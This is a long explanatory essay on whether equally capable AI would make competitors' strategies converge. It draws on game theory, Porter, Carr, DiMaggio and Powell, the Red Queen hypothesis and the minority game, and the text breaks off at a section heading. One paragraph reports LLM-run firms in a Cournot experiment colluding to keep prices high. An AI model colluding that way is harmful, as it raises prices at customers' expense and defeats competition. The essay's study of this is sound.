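# Would equally capable AI make rivals' strategies alike?

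## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Companies, governments and AI developers increasingly use AI to work out how to compete with one another. People disagree about what would happen to their strategies if all of them had equally capable AI. One argument is that the rivals would find the same best strategies, copy each other almost at once and lose most of what made them different. The opposing argument is that competition in a complicated world would keep rewarding new and different strategies, however good everyone's tools became. In this debate, an actor is any person, firm, state or AI developer that pursues its own goals and may use AI to do so.

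Two supermarket chains in the same city might each ask an AI adviser whether to compete on price or to offer something the other chain lacks. The advisers come from different companies but perform equally well. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put dilemmas of this kind to ChatGPT, Claude and other large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. Across seven common business tensions, the models mostly leaned the same way whatever the company's circumstances. For example, they favoured differentiation over selling a standard product, helping workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term. The researchers wrote that, on strategy, an LLM may resemble "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

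So both chains probably get the same advice, which is to stand out. Following it makes them more alike if both open the same organic aisle, but less alike if one opens the aisle and the other starts delivering at midnight.

### The argument that rivals will grow alike

The homogenisation argument has three premises.

1. Equally capable tools, given the same problem, find the same best answer.
2. If one actor does gain an advantage, its rivals' tools soon detect and copy it.
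3. Actors that do not copy lose ground to those that do, until they fall into line or drop out.

It follows that strategic diversity, meaning how much the strategies in a group differ from one another, falls over time. That fall is homogenisation.

Business writers make this argument most directly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* predicts that "everyone with similar data will come to similar AI-driven conclusions". *Beware the Agentic Convergence Trap* (van Esch, Cui and Black, 2026) cites hotels, grocery shops and housing, where pricing and promotion tools have made competitors act alike without the companies agreeing to do so.

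The MIT Sloan article applies a standard test from management theory, which holds that a lasting advantage must be valuable, unique to one company and hard to imitate. AI is valuable, but it fails the other two conditions because every company can buy it. AI also lets rivals copy an innovator faster. In finance, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) reports that traditional fund managers need months to put a newly published trading signal to use, while AI systems that scan research papers and patent filings need days. This comparison covers only published signals, and a fund that keeps its method secret leaves those systems much less to copy. The paper also gives job security as a reason for convergence. A team that does badly with a proven model is safer in its job than one that fails with an unusual model, so rivals may settle on the same respectable practice even when it is not the best available.

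Jay Barney, a management scholar writing for the BCG Henderson Institute, expects that all surviving companies in a sector will soon have adopted generative AI, which implies that those that refuse to copy their rivals will not survive. He also expects generative AI to remove advantages more often than it confers them.

This argument has a gap, because companies can lose their advantages over one another and still differ. Two restaurants can earn identical profits, with neither having an edge, while one serves noodles and the other serves steak. The MIT Sloan article leaves room for such differences with what it calls residual heterogeneity, a company's ability to go beyond what is open to everyone. It attributes this ability to human creativity, but a good location or loyal customers might also provide it.

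### The argument that variety will persist

The counterargument also has three premises.

1. The best answer depends on what rivals do, so an answer can stop being best once everyone adopts it.
2. Actors differ in goals and position, so equally good reasoning leads them to different plans.
3. Each solution creates new problems, including for the rivals who must respond to it, so there is always something further to find.

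If these hold, competition goes on rewarding difference among actors whose tools are equally good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a story about three bridges to illustrate how the best choice can depend on a rival. A traveller has to cross a river. One bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one traveller in ten at another, and cobras kill one in five at the last. Any competent adviser would recommend the safe bridge. The homogenisation argument is right about choices like this, where nothing on the far bank reacts to what the traveller chooses. In a second version, the traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer will shoot him if she has picked the bridge he crosses. If good reasoning leads to the safe bridge, the pursuer, who reasons just as well, will be waiting there. The same is true of any other bridge that reasoning singles out.

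Many business questions, such as how to route a delivery van or cut a warehouse's electricity bill, resemble the river without the pursuer, because the best answer doesn't depend on what an opponent does. Whether to open a shop next door to a rival's depends partly on how the rival will respond.

A milder version of the effect appears wherever buyers reward originality. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people deciding whether to use AI, in which an AI-assisted work loses value as similar works become common. As the share of people using AI rises, the payoff from using it, compared with working unaided, falls in a straight line, at a rate that depends on how narrow the range of AI outputs is.

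There is less evidence that solutions create new problems. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play out strategic scenarios and react to one another's moves. From these exercises, he foresees states using AI strategists that trade dozens of moves a day, looking for an opening. He calls the evidence anecdotal. Constant moves also don't guarantee variety, since two rivals could go through the same moves one after the other.

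### Some game theory

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes the disagreement easier to state precisely. A strategy is a plan that says what an actor will do in each situation it may face. A best reply is the strategy with the best result for an actor, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others, so no actor gains by changing only its own strategy. In a zero-sum game between two actors, whatever one gains the other loses.

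Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game small enough to write out in full. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In every cell at least one player would rather have thrown something else, so no pair of fixed throws is an equilibrium. But players can use a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose one player throws rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Rock then earns the opponent (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = 0 on average, and paper and scissors also earn 0. All three replies do equally well, so this mix is itself a best reply, and two players who both use it are in equilibrium.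 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* runs the same check on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

Two perfect players of rock-paper-scissors therefore have identical strategies but still make different throws two-thirds of the time. A researcher would find plenty of diversity in their throws but none in their strategies.

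The bridge story has the same kind of solution. Suppose the fugitive cares only about getting across alive and the pursuer only about stopping him. With the risks given above, he should choose the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocky one 33% and the one with cobras 37%. She should wait at those bridges about 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. He chooses the cobra bridge most often because she is there least often. Both reason correctly from the same information, but their plans differ because they have different goals.

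In a coordination game, players gain by choosing the same action. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is the stag hunt. Two hunters who both go after a deer get 2 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the deer alone gets nothing. Each hunter does best by matching the other, but skill alone does not settle which animal they hunt, since both hunting deer and both hunting hare are equilibria. In a divergence game, players gain by choosing different actions, as when two shops would do better in separate neighbourhoods than on one street. Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these games rivals are playing.

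Exactly equal ability can even prevent rivals from reaching an equilibrium. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) study two computer agents that each commit in advance to repeating a block of actions forever. Longer blocks take more computing power. Li and Deng consider agents whose power grows without limit while the relative gap between them shrinks to zero. They prove that such agents can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if their block lengths always differ slightly, but not in some games if the lengths are exactly equal.

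In matching pennies, for example, if both players repeat blocks of moves of equal length, the player who wants a match can copy the rival's block and win every round. The rival would then want to reverse its own block, and so on without end. If one block is a single step longer, every position in one block eventually meets every position in the other, so copying gains nothing. The theorem concerns agents that use all their power and do not learn as they play, so it does not closely describe a real market. It does show that we cannot safely assume equally capable agents will settle on the same answer.

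### Equal capability, same model, same advice, same conduct

Writers on this subject often conflate four claims, none of which guarantees the next: that rivals' AI tools are equally capable, that rivals use the same model, that they receive the same advice, and that they behave the same way.

Equal capability means that the tools perform equally well, even if they are different models or give different answers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, distinguish how good a model is overall from what it is relatively good at. In their game, AI developers spend money on skills such as mathematics and coding to beat rival models in head-to-head comparisons. When developers turn money into skill in the same way, the game has an equilibrium in which their models share the same skill profile. But if each of two developers has a fourfold advantage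 in a different skill, there is an equilibrium in which each invests only in the skill where it has the advantage.

The paper then examines data from LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between competing models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. The top of the field has become more crowded, and developers improve fastest in categories where they lag, but they keep distinct strengths. The reverse is also mathematically possible. In one worked example, two developers with very different technologies invest in entirely different inputs and end up with nearly identical profiles.

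A single algorithm can also give different users different advice. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes an experiment in which people run firms in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Collective advice averages all the firms' best replies and gives every firm the same figure, while individualised advice fits the recommendation to each firm's situation. In the supermarket case, by contrast, different models gave the same advice.

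A person still decides how to act on an AI's advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines entries to competitions on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to solve a shared problem. After ChatGPT's release, the entries grew more alike in syntax (how the code is written), and more of them used 42 as the arbitrary starting value for their random-number generators. The study found no comparable narrowing in what the code was meant to do. Counting shared phrases or habits could therefore exaggerate how far strategies have converged.

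### Whether alike rivals compete harder

How similar rivals are does not by itself determine how hard they compete. Two petrol stations that sell the same fuel on the same corner may cut prices until neither makes a profit, because drivers have no reason besides price to prefer one of them. But they may also find it easy to keep prices high together, since each can predict what the other will do.

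In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by LLMs colluded by holding production down, which keeps prices up at customers' expense. When some firms committed to playing best replies instead, the market moved back towards its Nash equilibrium. Larger firms did the most to sustain the collusion, while smaller firms gained more, in percentage terms, by abandoning it. Similar conduct therefore weakened competition but also rewarded the firm that behaved differently. Mazarr imagines the opposite case, in which states with similar tools manoeuvre relentlessly.

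### One power or several

When the actors are states or AI developers, the number of them that hold serious power also matters. A world is unipolar if one power can dominate the rest, and multipolar if it has several powers and none can. Scholars of international relations usually call a world with two powers bipolar, but some writers use multipolar for any world that is not unipolar, according to an entry on the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Writing on AI safety tends to use this looser sense. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, for example, applies the term to any future in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

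The number of powers in a world does not determine how much variety there is. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. Several powers could also all follow the same plan.

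Bostrom adds that a singleton might form without conquest if every advanced culture came to accept fundamentally the same values. Such a convergence of goals would end the rivalry, but a convergence of strategies would not necessarily do so. Two states that want the same strait might both decide to fortify it, for example, and their similar strategies would bring them no closer to peace.

The claim that equally capable AI makes rivals' strategies alike has no single author. Economists and sociologists developed the older theories of why competitors imitate one another, while biologists and economists developed theories of why variety survives. Writers on the long-term future of AI added the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that if one group can use a strategy to gain influence, other groups of similar size can use an equivalent one. Computer scientists study algorithmic monoculture,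 in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Management scholars recently devoted a special issue of a journal to the question in its title, *Can AI Do Strategy?* The following sections cover these literatures in roughly the order they arose.

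## Why competitors copy one another: theories from 1950 to 2003

Companies and states became similar long before AI could advise them. Scholars have proposed several mechanisms for this, and one of the earliest does not require copying.

### Survival and imitation among companies

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) begins with a problem for the textbook idea that companies maximise profit. A manager choosing between two plans usually faces two overlapping ranges of possible results, so nobody can say in advance which plan will earn more. Companies nonetheless survive if they actually make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were thinking.

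Alchian illustrates how far this sorting can go by itself with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon everyone still moving is on that road. An observer might credit them with foresight, although they were lucky. In his business example, wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Companies that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average company uses less labour relative to capital than before even though no single company has changed.

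Alchian then adds that managers who cannot work out what is best copy whatever successful companies have in common. He uses this imitation to explain conventional mark-ups, orthodox accounting ratios and the habit of following a competitor's prices. Copying also spares managers from making their own decisions, which would look "inexcusable" if they went wrong.

The habits people copy from a successful company may not be the reason it succeeded. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and rivals that adopted its habits would then grow more alike without getting any better.

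Some variety survives all this, partly because companies have to make a profit but not the largest possible profit, so two with quite different methods can both stay in business. Imitators also make mistakes, and a few end up with something better than the original, which others then copy. Alchian therefore treats imperfect imitation as a source of innovation. Conditions change as well. If the petrol stations move to another road, travellers who had run out of fuel there can set off again, but nobody would be on that road if everyone had copied the first lucky travellers.

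### Armies that copy and armies that differ

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher government protects states from one another, and any of them might use force. If one state finds a better way to fight, its rivals must match it or accept the danger. Waltz therefore expected "a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors" (quoted in Arreguín-Toft, *How the Weak Win Wars*, 2001). States disappear much less often than companies go bankrupt, so fear of defeat probably explains more of the sameness among states than selection does.

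Arreguín-Toft builds on Waltz but argues that armies copy different models in different parts of the world. After the Second World War, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union prepared for fast wars between large mechanised forces. Rebels in Algeria, Cuba, Malaya and Vietnam instead copied the long guerrilla war that Mao Zedong had won in China against a better-equipped enemy. Imitation made the members of each group alike, but the two groups stayed very different.

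He then tested whether such a difference helps the weaker side. His sample contains 173 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He calls an approach direct if it targets the enemy's armed forces to destroy their capacity to fight, and indirect if it aims to break the enemy's will, as guerrilla warfare and attacks on civilians usually do.

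The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of approach, but the weak side won 63% of those in which the approaches differed. Wars lasted 4.9 years on average when the approaches differed and 2.7 years when they were the same. This fits Arreguín-Toft's explanation that a long war against a much weaker enemy erodes support at home.

The second percentage comes from few wars. A reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the figures from Arreguín-Toft's later book, where the approaches matched in 151 wars and differed in 22. Weak sides therefore won about 14 wars when the approaches differed and about 35 when they matched. Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, and he cautions that he can show only a correlation. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population willing to help them, so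 the weak sides that could fight this way may have had better chances from the start. Outside help does not seem to explain the result, since weak sides without it were still three times as likely to win when the approaches differed as when they matched.

A different approach can also stop working once the opponent adapts. In the South African War, the Boers turned to guerrilla warfare after the British captured their capital Bloemfontein in 1900. The British put civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died, and went on to win. Arreguín-Toft classifies the war by its final phase, as one in which the two sides' approaches matched. If he is right that the strong side gains when approaches match and the weak side gains when they differ, unequal enemies are playing something close to matching pennies. Neither side then has a fixed approach that the other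 can't counter.

### Pressure from governments and professions

Organisations that hardly compete also grow alike. The sociologist Max Weber feared that bureaucracy would become an "iron cage", controlling people so efficiently that nobody could escape it. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition in driving the spread of bureaucracy. They describe a paradox in which rational people trying to change their own organisations make the organisations in their field more similar.

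DiMaggio and Powell (1983) described three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike: coercive, mimetic and normative. Coercive pressure comes from whoever an organisation depends on. If every hospital in a region gets most of its money from one health ministry, they will probably all keep records the way the ministry wants. Mimetic pressure arises when goals are vague or nobody understands a technology well, because copying a respected organisation then seems safer than inventing something. Normative pressure comes from professional training. Managers who took the same courses and belong to the same associations bring the same ideas to each new employer.

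Mimetic pressure is similar to Alchian's imitation, but a practice that spreads through mimetic pressure can last without helping anyone make a profit. For example, a company might open an innovation department because respectable companies have one.

These pressures most directly affect structure and procedure, and organisations with the same structure can still pursue different strategies. Two banks may run identical compliance departments because the same regulator inspects both, while one lends to farmers and the other to shipping lines.

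### Best practice and the productivity frontier

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School blamed much of the convergence on managers. In *What Is Strategy?*, Porter (1996) distinguished operational effectiveness, which means doing the same things better than rivals, from strategy, which means doing different things. This definition of strategy is narrower than the one in game theory, where any complete plan is a strategy.

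Porter's argument depends on the productivity frontier, his term for the most value a company can deliver at a given cost, using the best technology, skills and methods available at the time. A company that falls short of it is wasting something, so it can cut costs and improve its product at once. Japanese manufacturers did both in the 1980s, when they were far ahead of their Western rivals.

Companies compare themselves with the leaders and adopt their methods, often with help from the same consultants. They outsource work to specialists who often serve their rivals too. New technology keeps pushing the frontier outward, but everyone follows it, so each company improves without gaining on the others. Eventually they all do much the same things and none can pull ahead for long, which Porter calls competitive convergence.

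Porter's example is commercial printing in the United States, where the big companies served all the same types of customer, bought the same new machines and ran them faster with smaller crews. Productivity rose, but customers and equipment suppliers kept the gains. The profit margin of the industry leader, R.R. Donnelley, fell from consistently above 7% in the 1980s to below 4.6% in 1995. His account would predict this fall, but one company's margins are not enough to establish that copying caused it.

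The frontier is a curve, however, so a company cannot choose its position on it from best practice alone. A budget hotel and a grand hotel can both be as efficient as anyone knows how to make them. Once a company reaches the frontier, it can get more of one thing only by giving up another. In 1995, Honda found it could make a cheaper Civic only by leaving things out, so it replaced the rear disc brakes with cheaper drum brakes.

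Porter argues that such trade-offs also protect a successful position from imitators. Southwest Airlines flew short routes between midsize cities and secondary airports at low fares. It kept each plane at the gate for only 15 minutes, which let it fly more often with fewer aircraft. To do this, it served no meals, assigned no seats, transferred no bags to other airlines and flew only Boeing 737s.

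Continental Airlines saw how well this worked and started a similar service, Continental Lite, while still running its full-service airline. It cut meals and first class on the new routes, lowered fares and shortened turnarounds. But congestion at hub airports and waits for bags from connecting flights still delayed its planes. Continental could not pay travel agents their normal commissions out of the lower fares, but it needed the agents for its other routes, so it cut commissions everywhere, which angered them. The airline received a thousand complaints a day and lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and its chief executive lost his job.

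Continental had access to the same planes, gates and ticketing systems as Southwest. It failed to copy Southwest because the activities that made Southwest cheap were incompatible with those that Continental's full-service passengers paid for. Porter argues that trade-offs also arise because a company known for one kind of product may confuse customers by selling another, and because employees without clear priorities make inconsistent decisions.

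His cases illustrate the mechanism well, but he chose them for that purpose, so they do not show how often trade-offs are this severe. He also concedes that some trade-offs turn out to be false. Manufacturers once thought that fewer defects must mean higher costs, until better methods reduced both.

### Technology that everyone can buy

Nicholas Carr, then an editor at *Harvard Business Review*, thought that computers would soon stop giving any company an edge. *IT Doesn't Matter* (Carr, 2003) distinguishes proprietary technologies, such as a patented drug, which one company can keep to itself, from infrastructural technologies, such as railways. Infrastructural technologies are worth far more when many people share them, so they nearly always end up open to all.

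Before that happens, early users can do well. At the start of the twentieth century, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts had its factory near one of the first big hydroelectric plants, at Niagara Falls. Other manufacturers gained by understanding electricity better than their rivals did. They put a motor in each machine and got rid of the pulleys, while many factories used a generator to drive their old system of pulleys and gears.

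The opportunity to gain an edge from electricity closed quickly because everyone could see it. The number of central power stations run by utilities rose from 468 in 1889 to 4,364 in 1917. Prices fell, equipment makers settled on common standards, and good practice was built into new factories, which came with plenty of well-placed power outlets. By then electricity was essential, but it no longer set one manufacturer apart from another.

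Carr believed that information technology was going the same way. Processing power that cost $480 in 1978 cost $4 in 1995. Companies that buy the same accounting or supply-chain program also acquire the same procedures, because these are built into the software. He advised managers to spend less on computers and let impatient rivals pay to experiment with new technology.

The next month's issue of the magazine carried more than a dozen letters in reply, according to *Does IT Matter to Higher Education?* (McCredie, 2003). *Does Nick Carr Matter?*, a strategy+business review of Carr's follow-up book, called the book "flawed — but right".

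Carr's history shows that technologies stop giving any one company an advantage, but factories on the same electricity grid still made products as different as bolts, biscuits and pianos. He also says the railways made a new strategy possible, because manufacturers could now build huge plants and sell to customers far away. His point about software comes closer to homogenisation, because the shared product affects how a company works. AI goes a step further, since it may also advise a company on what to make, which an electricity supply cannot do.

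Carr's premise that only scarce things give an advantage was already familiar in management theory. In 1991, Barney's *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage* had set out four conditions: a resource must be valuable, rare, hard to imitate and impossible for rivals to replace with a substitute. Software on general sale is not rare, but companies also own things that meet all four conditions. Barney's theory gives three reasons why rivals may be unable to copy them. The resource may depend on history, like a site that a shop bought before the city grew around it. It may consist of relationships among many people. Or nobody may know exactly why the company does so well, so a rival cannot tell what to imitate.

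Barney, who later applied this reasoning to AI, assumed that companies' resources differ and that the differences last. The theory therefore explains how lasting differences protect an advantage, but we cannot use it to determine whether they would survive a technology that makes imitation much easier.

### What better tools would speed up, and what they would not

AI would most clearly speed up the search for best practices and their spread. Porter observed that methods that work in many settings already spread fastest. An AI system that can study a rival's products, prices and job advertisements could help them spread even faster. It would probably also copy more accurately, removing some of the accidental variety that Alchian saw in clumsy imitation.

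Normative pressure might also grow. If managers everywhere consult a handful of AI models, those models could come to have the influence that business schools have now. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina found that different chatbots lean towards the same strategic advice, which suggests this could happen. Coercive pressure depends on laws and funders, so better tools would not change it much unless regulators began to require particular systems.

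Yet better tools would weaken one of the main motives for copying. In both Alchian's account and DiMaggio and Powell's, people imitate because they cannot tell what would work for them. Continental knew what Southwest did but wrongly thought it could do the same while remaining a full-service airline. A more capable adviser might have told it to leave Southwest's routes alone. Some of the convergence in these theories comes from errors like this one, which good AI should make rarer.

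AI would make complicated systems easier to copy. Porter thinks activities that reinforce one another are much harder to imitate together than separately. If a company's success depends on ten activities, and an imitator has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the imitator will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 99%, that figure rises to about 90%. A modest improvement in copying each activity could therefore remove most of the protection that complexity gives, provided the imitator is free to adopt all of them.

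Knowing which strategy works is often not enough to adopt it. Carmike Cinemas, another of Porter's examples, operated only in towns with fewer than 200,000 people and was often the only cinema there. A rival that learned all of Carmike's methods could still find that a small town had no room for a second cinema. The maker of Ivory, a cheap everyday soap, could copy Neutrogena's recipe far more easily than Neutrogena's medical reputation. Armies face the same difficulty. Arreguín-Toft points out that soldiers and equipment prepared for one kind of war do not readily suit another. A general staff might identify the best response to an enemy's strategy years before it has the forces to carry it out.

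Technology could still remove some trade-offs. Ikea keeps its prices low partly by having customers find their own way around the shop. A cheap AI sales assistant might let Ikea offer detailed advice as well, and would let every other furniture shop do so at the same cost. But loading meals onto a plane would still keep it at the gate for longer.

Trade-offs, location and history mostly preserve differences that rivals already have, but they do not explain why new ones keep appearing. Biologists and economists were trying to explain that during some of the same decades.

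## Why competition keeps producing variety

New strategies are useful when actors face new problems. Some problems come from outside the competition, such as a drought or a new disease. Competitors create others by responding to one another, as when one shop cuts its prices and the shop across the street must decide how to respond. Better tools could make rivals respond faster, though they would not make droughts more frequent.

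### The Red Queen

The biologist Leigh Van Valen thought that rivals drove evolution more than the physical world did. Several journals, including *Nature*, rejected his paper, so in 1973 he founded a journal and published it there. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* describes his data, the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms. Of the brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals, 180 families lasted at least 10 million years, but only four of those lasted more than 250 million. When he plotted the number of survivors on a logarithmic scale against age, he got nearly straight lines, which meant that an old group was about as likely to die out in the next million years as a young one.

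Solé (2022) explains in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* that extinction at a constant rate follows the same mathematics as radioactive decay. If the rate is *d* per million years, half of the species are gone after (ln 2)/*d* million years. At a rate of 0.1, half would disappear in about 7 million years, and half of the survivors in the next 7.

This is puzzling if natural selection keeps making species better adapted. Van Valen argued that their predators, prey, parasites and competitors are adapting too, so on average no species becomes safer. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do" to stay in the same place. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) quotes his view that living things could keep this process going even if the physical environment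 didn't change.

The fossil evidence for this is weaker than Van Valen believed. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life notes that extinction rates have varied enormously and that one species rarely drives another to extinction. Lions and hyenas have fought in Africa for about 3 million years without either changing much in form. The atlas favors the Court Jester hypothesis, in which unpredictable changes in the physical world cause most evolution and extinction.

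There is also evidence that older groups of marine animals survive extinction events more often. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, explain this without assuming that any group grows hardier with age. Vulnerable groups die out early, so the old groups are mostly those that were robust from the start. The pattern counts against a constant extinction rate but not necessarily against the Red Queen hypothesis. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, argues that the hypothesis is compatible with young species dying out more often.

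Solé describes a possible compromise in which rivals matter most over short periods, while climate and the movement of continents matter most over long ones. Laboratory studies of parasites and their hosts support the claim about short periods. Companies and states compete over years or decades, so the short-term evidence is probably the better guide to them.

But the Red Queen hypothesis explains why competitors keep changing, not why they differ from one another. If cheetahs get faster and every gazelle gets faster in response, the gazelles may be as alike as they were before.

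### When being rare pays

Some orchids have no nectar and attract pollinators by deception. Their flowers are either yellow or purple, and an insect that finds nothing in several yellow flowers starts to avoid yellow. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* (Christie and McNickle, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the proportions of the two colours. Each colour reproduced less successfully as it became more common. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, and it can preserve variety because whichever type becomes scarce does better.

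Competition does not always keep producing variety. Suppose yellow orchids did worse as they spread, but still did better than purple ones when nearly every orchid was yellow. The purple ones would then die out. For both types to last, each must do better than the other when it is rare.

*Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) distinguishes several reasons why being rare might be an advantage. Some female damselflies look like males, which may protect them from males' constant attempts to mate, but the disguise works less well as more females share it. Alternatively, males may learn to look for the most common kind of female, so any unusual appearance would help, whether or not it resembles a male's. Similarly, a company with an unusual strategy might gain just because its rivals have prepared for something else.

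Bacteria provide the clearest evidence that competitors can create new niches for one another. In a laboratory experiment that has run for more than 70,000 generations, twelve populations of *E. coli* descended from the same strain live in flasks and feed on glucose. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that nine of the twelve split into two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. In the best-studied population, one lineage grows faster on glucose, while the other is better at surviving once the glucose has run out and at consuming acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose that serves as a second food supply.

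*Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* describes similar splits in other experiments, where only the bacteria changed their environment. These results support the claim that solutions create new problems and opportunities, even among competitors that start out almost identical. But variety is not guaranteed, since three of the twelve populations did not form lasting pairs of lineages.

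### Forecasts that defeat themselves

People can anticipate one another, so they can make a popular choice unprofitable much faster than evolution can. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. He imagined 100 people deciding each week whether to go. They enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 turn up, they cannot consult one another, and they know only how many people came in previous weeks. Any forecast that everyone believes will be wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

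Arthur simulated the bar on a computer. He gave each person a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate. Attendance settled around an average of 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and the rest predicted fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing. Regular patterns soon vanished because, for example, people who expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier stayed at home, which broke the pattern.

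Arthur left open what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. They would all agree on which rule had been most accurate, so either all 100 would go or nobody would. They could avoid this while still sharing a strategy if it were a mixed one. If everyone went with probability 0.6, attendance would usually be between 50 and 70, provided their random choices were independent. If they all ran the same program and started its random-number generator from 42, as a growing number of the Kaggle entrants did, they would all make the same choice.

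The physicists Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified the bar problem into what became known as the minority game. An odd number of players, usually 1,001 in their simulations, each choose side A or side B, and everyone on the less crowded side wins a point. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win in any round. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible run of recent results. A player who remembers three rounds can see eight histories, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. For a player who remembers five rounds, there are more than 4 billion. Each player holds a few strategies picked at random and uses the one that would have scored best so far.

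Challet and Zhang found that groups with longer memories split more evenly between the two sides, so they wasted fewer points. When they mixed players with different memory lengths, those with longer memories won more often, although remembering more than about six rounds helped little. But no strategy was better than the others in the long run, so players had no reason to copy any one strategy permanently.

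They then tested copying by replacing the worst player with a clone of the best at regular intervals. With perfect cloning, the population eventually consisted of copies of one player, and the waste became enormous. When each clone could receive one new strategy in place of an old one, the group did better over time. Selecting the best therefore improved results only when something kept adding variety. This is a counterexample to the idea that copying winners is always a good policy, but a limited one, because the minority game rewards being different by design.

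### Why price competition pushes firms apart

Economists reached a more mixed conclusion about real products. Textbooks often explain Harold Hotelling's 1929 model with two ice-cream sellers on a one-kilometre beach. Customers are spread evenly along the beach, both sellers charge the same fixed price, and each customer goes to the nearer seller.

Suppose the sellers start 250 metres from opposite ends. Each has half the customers, who walk 125 metres on average. If one moves towards the other, she keeps everyone behind her and wins some of the people in between. Her rival can do the same, so they end up side by side in the middle without either copying the other. Each still has half the customers, so neither has gained anything, but the average walk has doubled to 250 metres.

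The result changes if the sellers can set their own prices. Two sellers standing together would undercut each other until the profit was gone. In 1979, the economists Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse analysed sellers who first choose where to stand and then set prices. They assumed that the inconvenience of walking rises with the square of the distance, and found that the sellers go to opposite ends of the beach.

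To see why, call the ends 0 and 1, the two prices p₁ and p₂, and the inconvenience of walking the whole beach *t*. A customer at point *x* is indifferent between the sellers when

p₁ + t*x*² = p₂ + t(1 − *x*)²

Solving for *x* gives the first seller's share of the customers, 1/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/2t. If ice cream costs nothing to make, each seller earns the most by charging *t*, for a profit of *t*/2. Suppose one seller now moves from her end a quarter of the way along the beach, and both set new prices. Her share rises from 50% to 54%, but she has to cut her price by 19%, so her profit falls by 12%.

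The two sellers here are equally good at everything, but they differ because each wants to avoid a price war. Real products have many characteristics, and in 1998 Andreas Irmen and Thisse found that when one characteristic matters enough to buyers, firms differ as much as possible in that one and match each other in the rest. Two rivals could therefore look nearly identical by most measures and still differ widely in the characteristic that affects their prices.

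### Two firms and two markets

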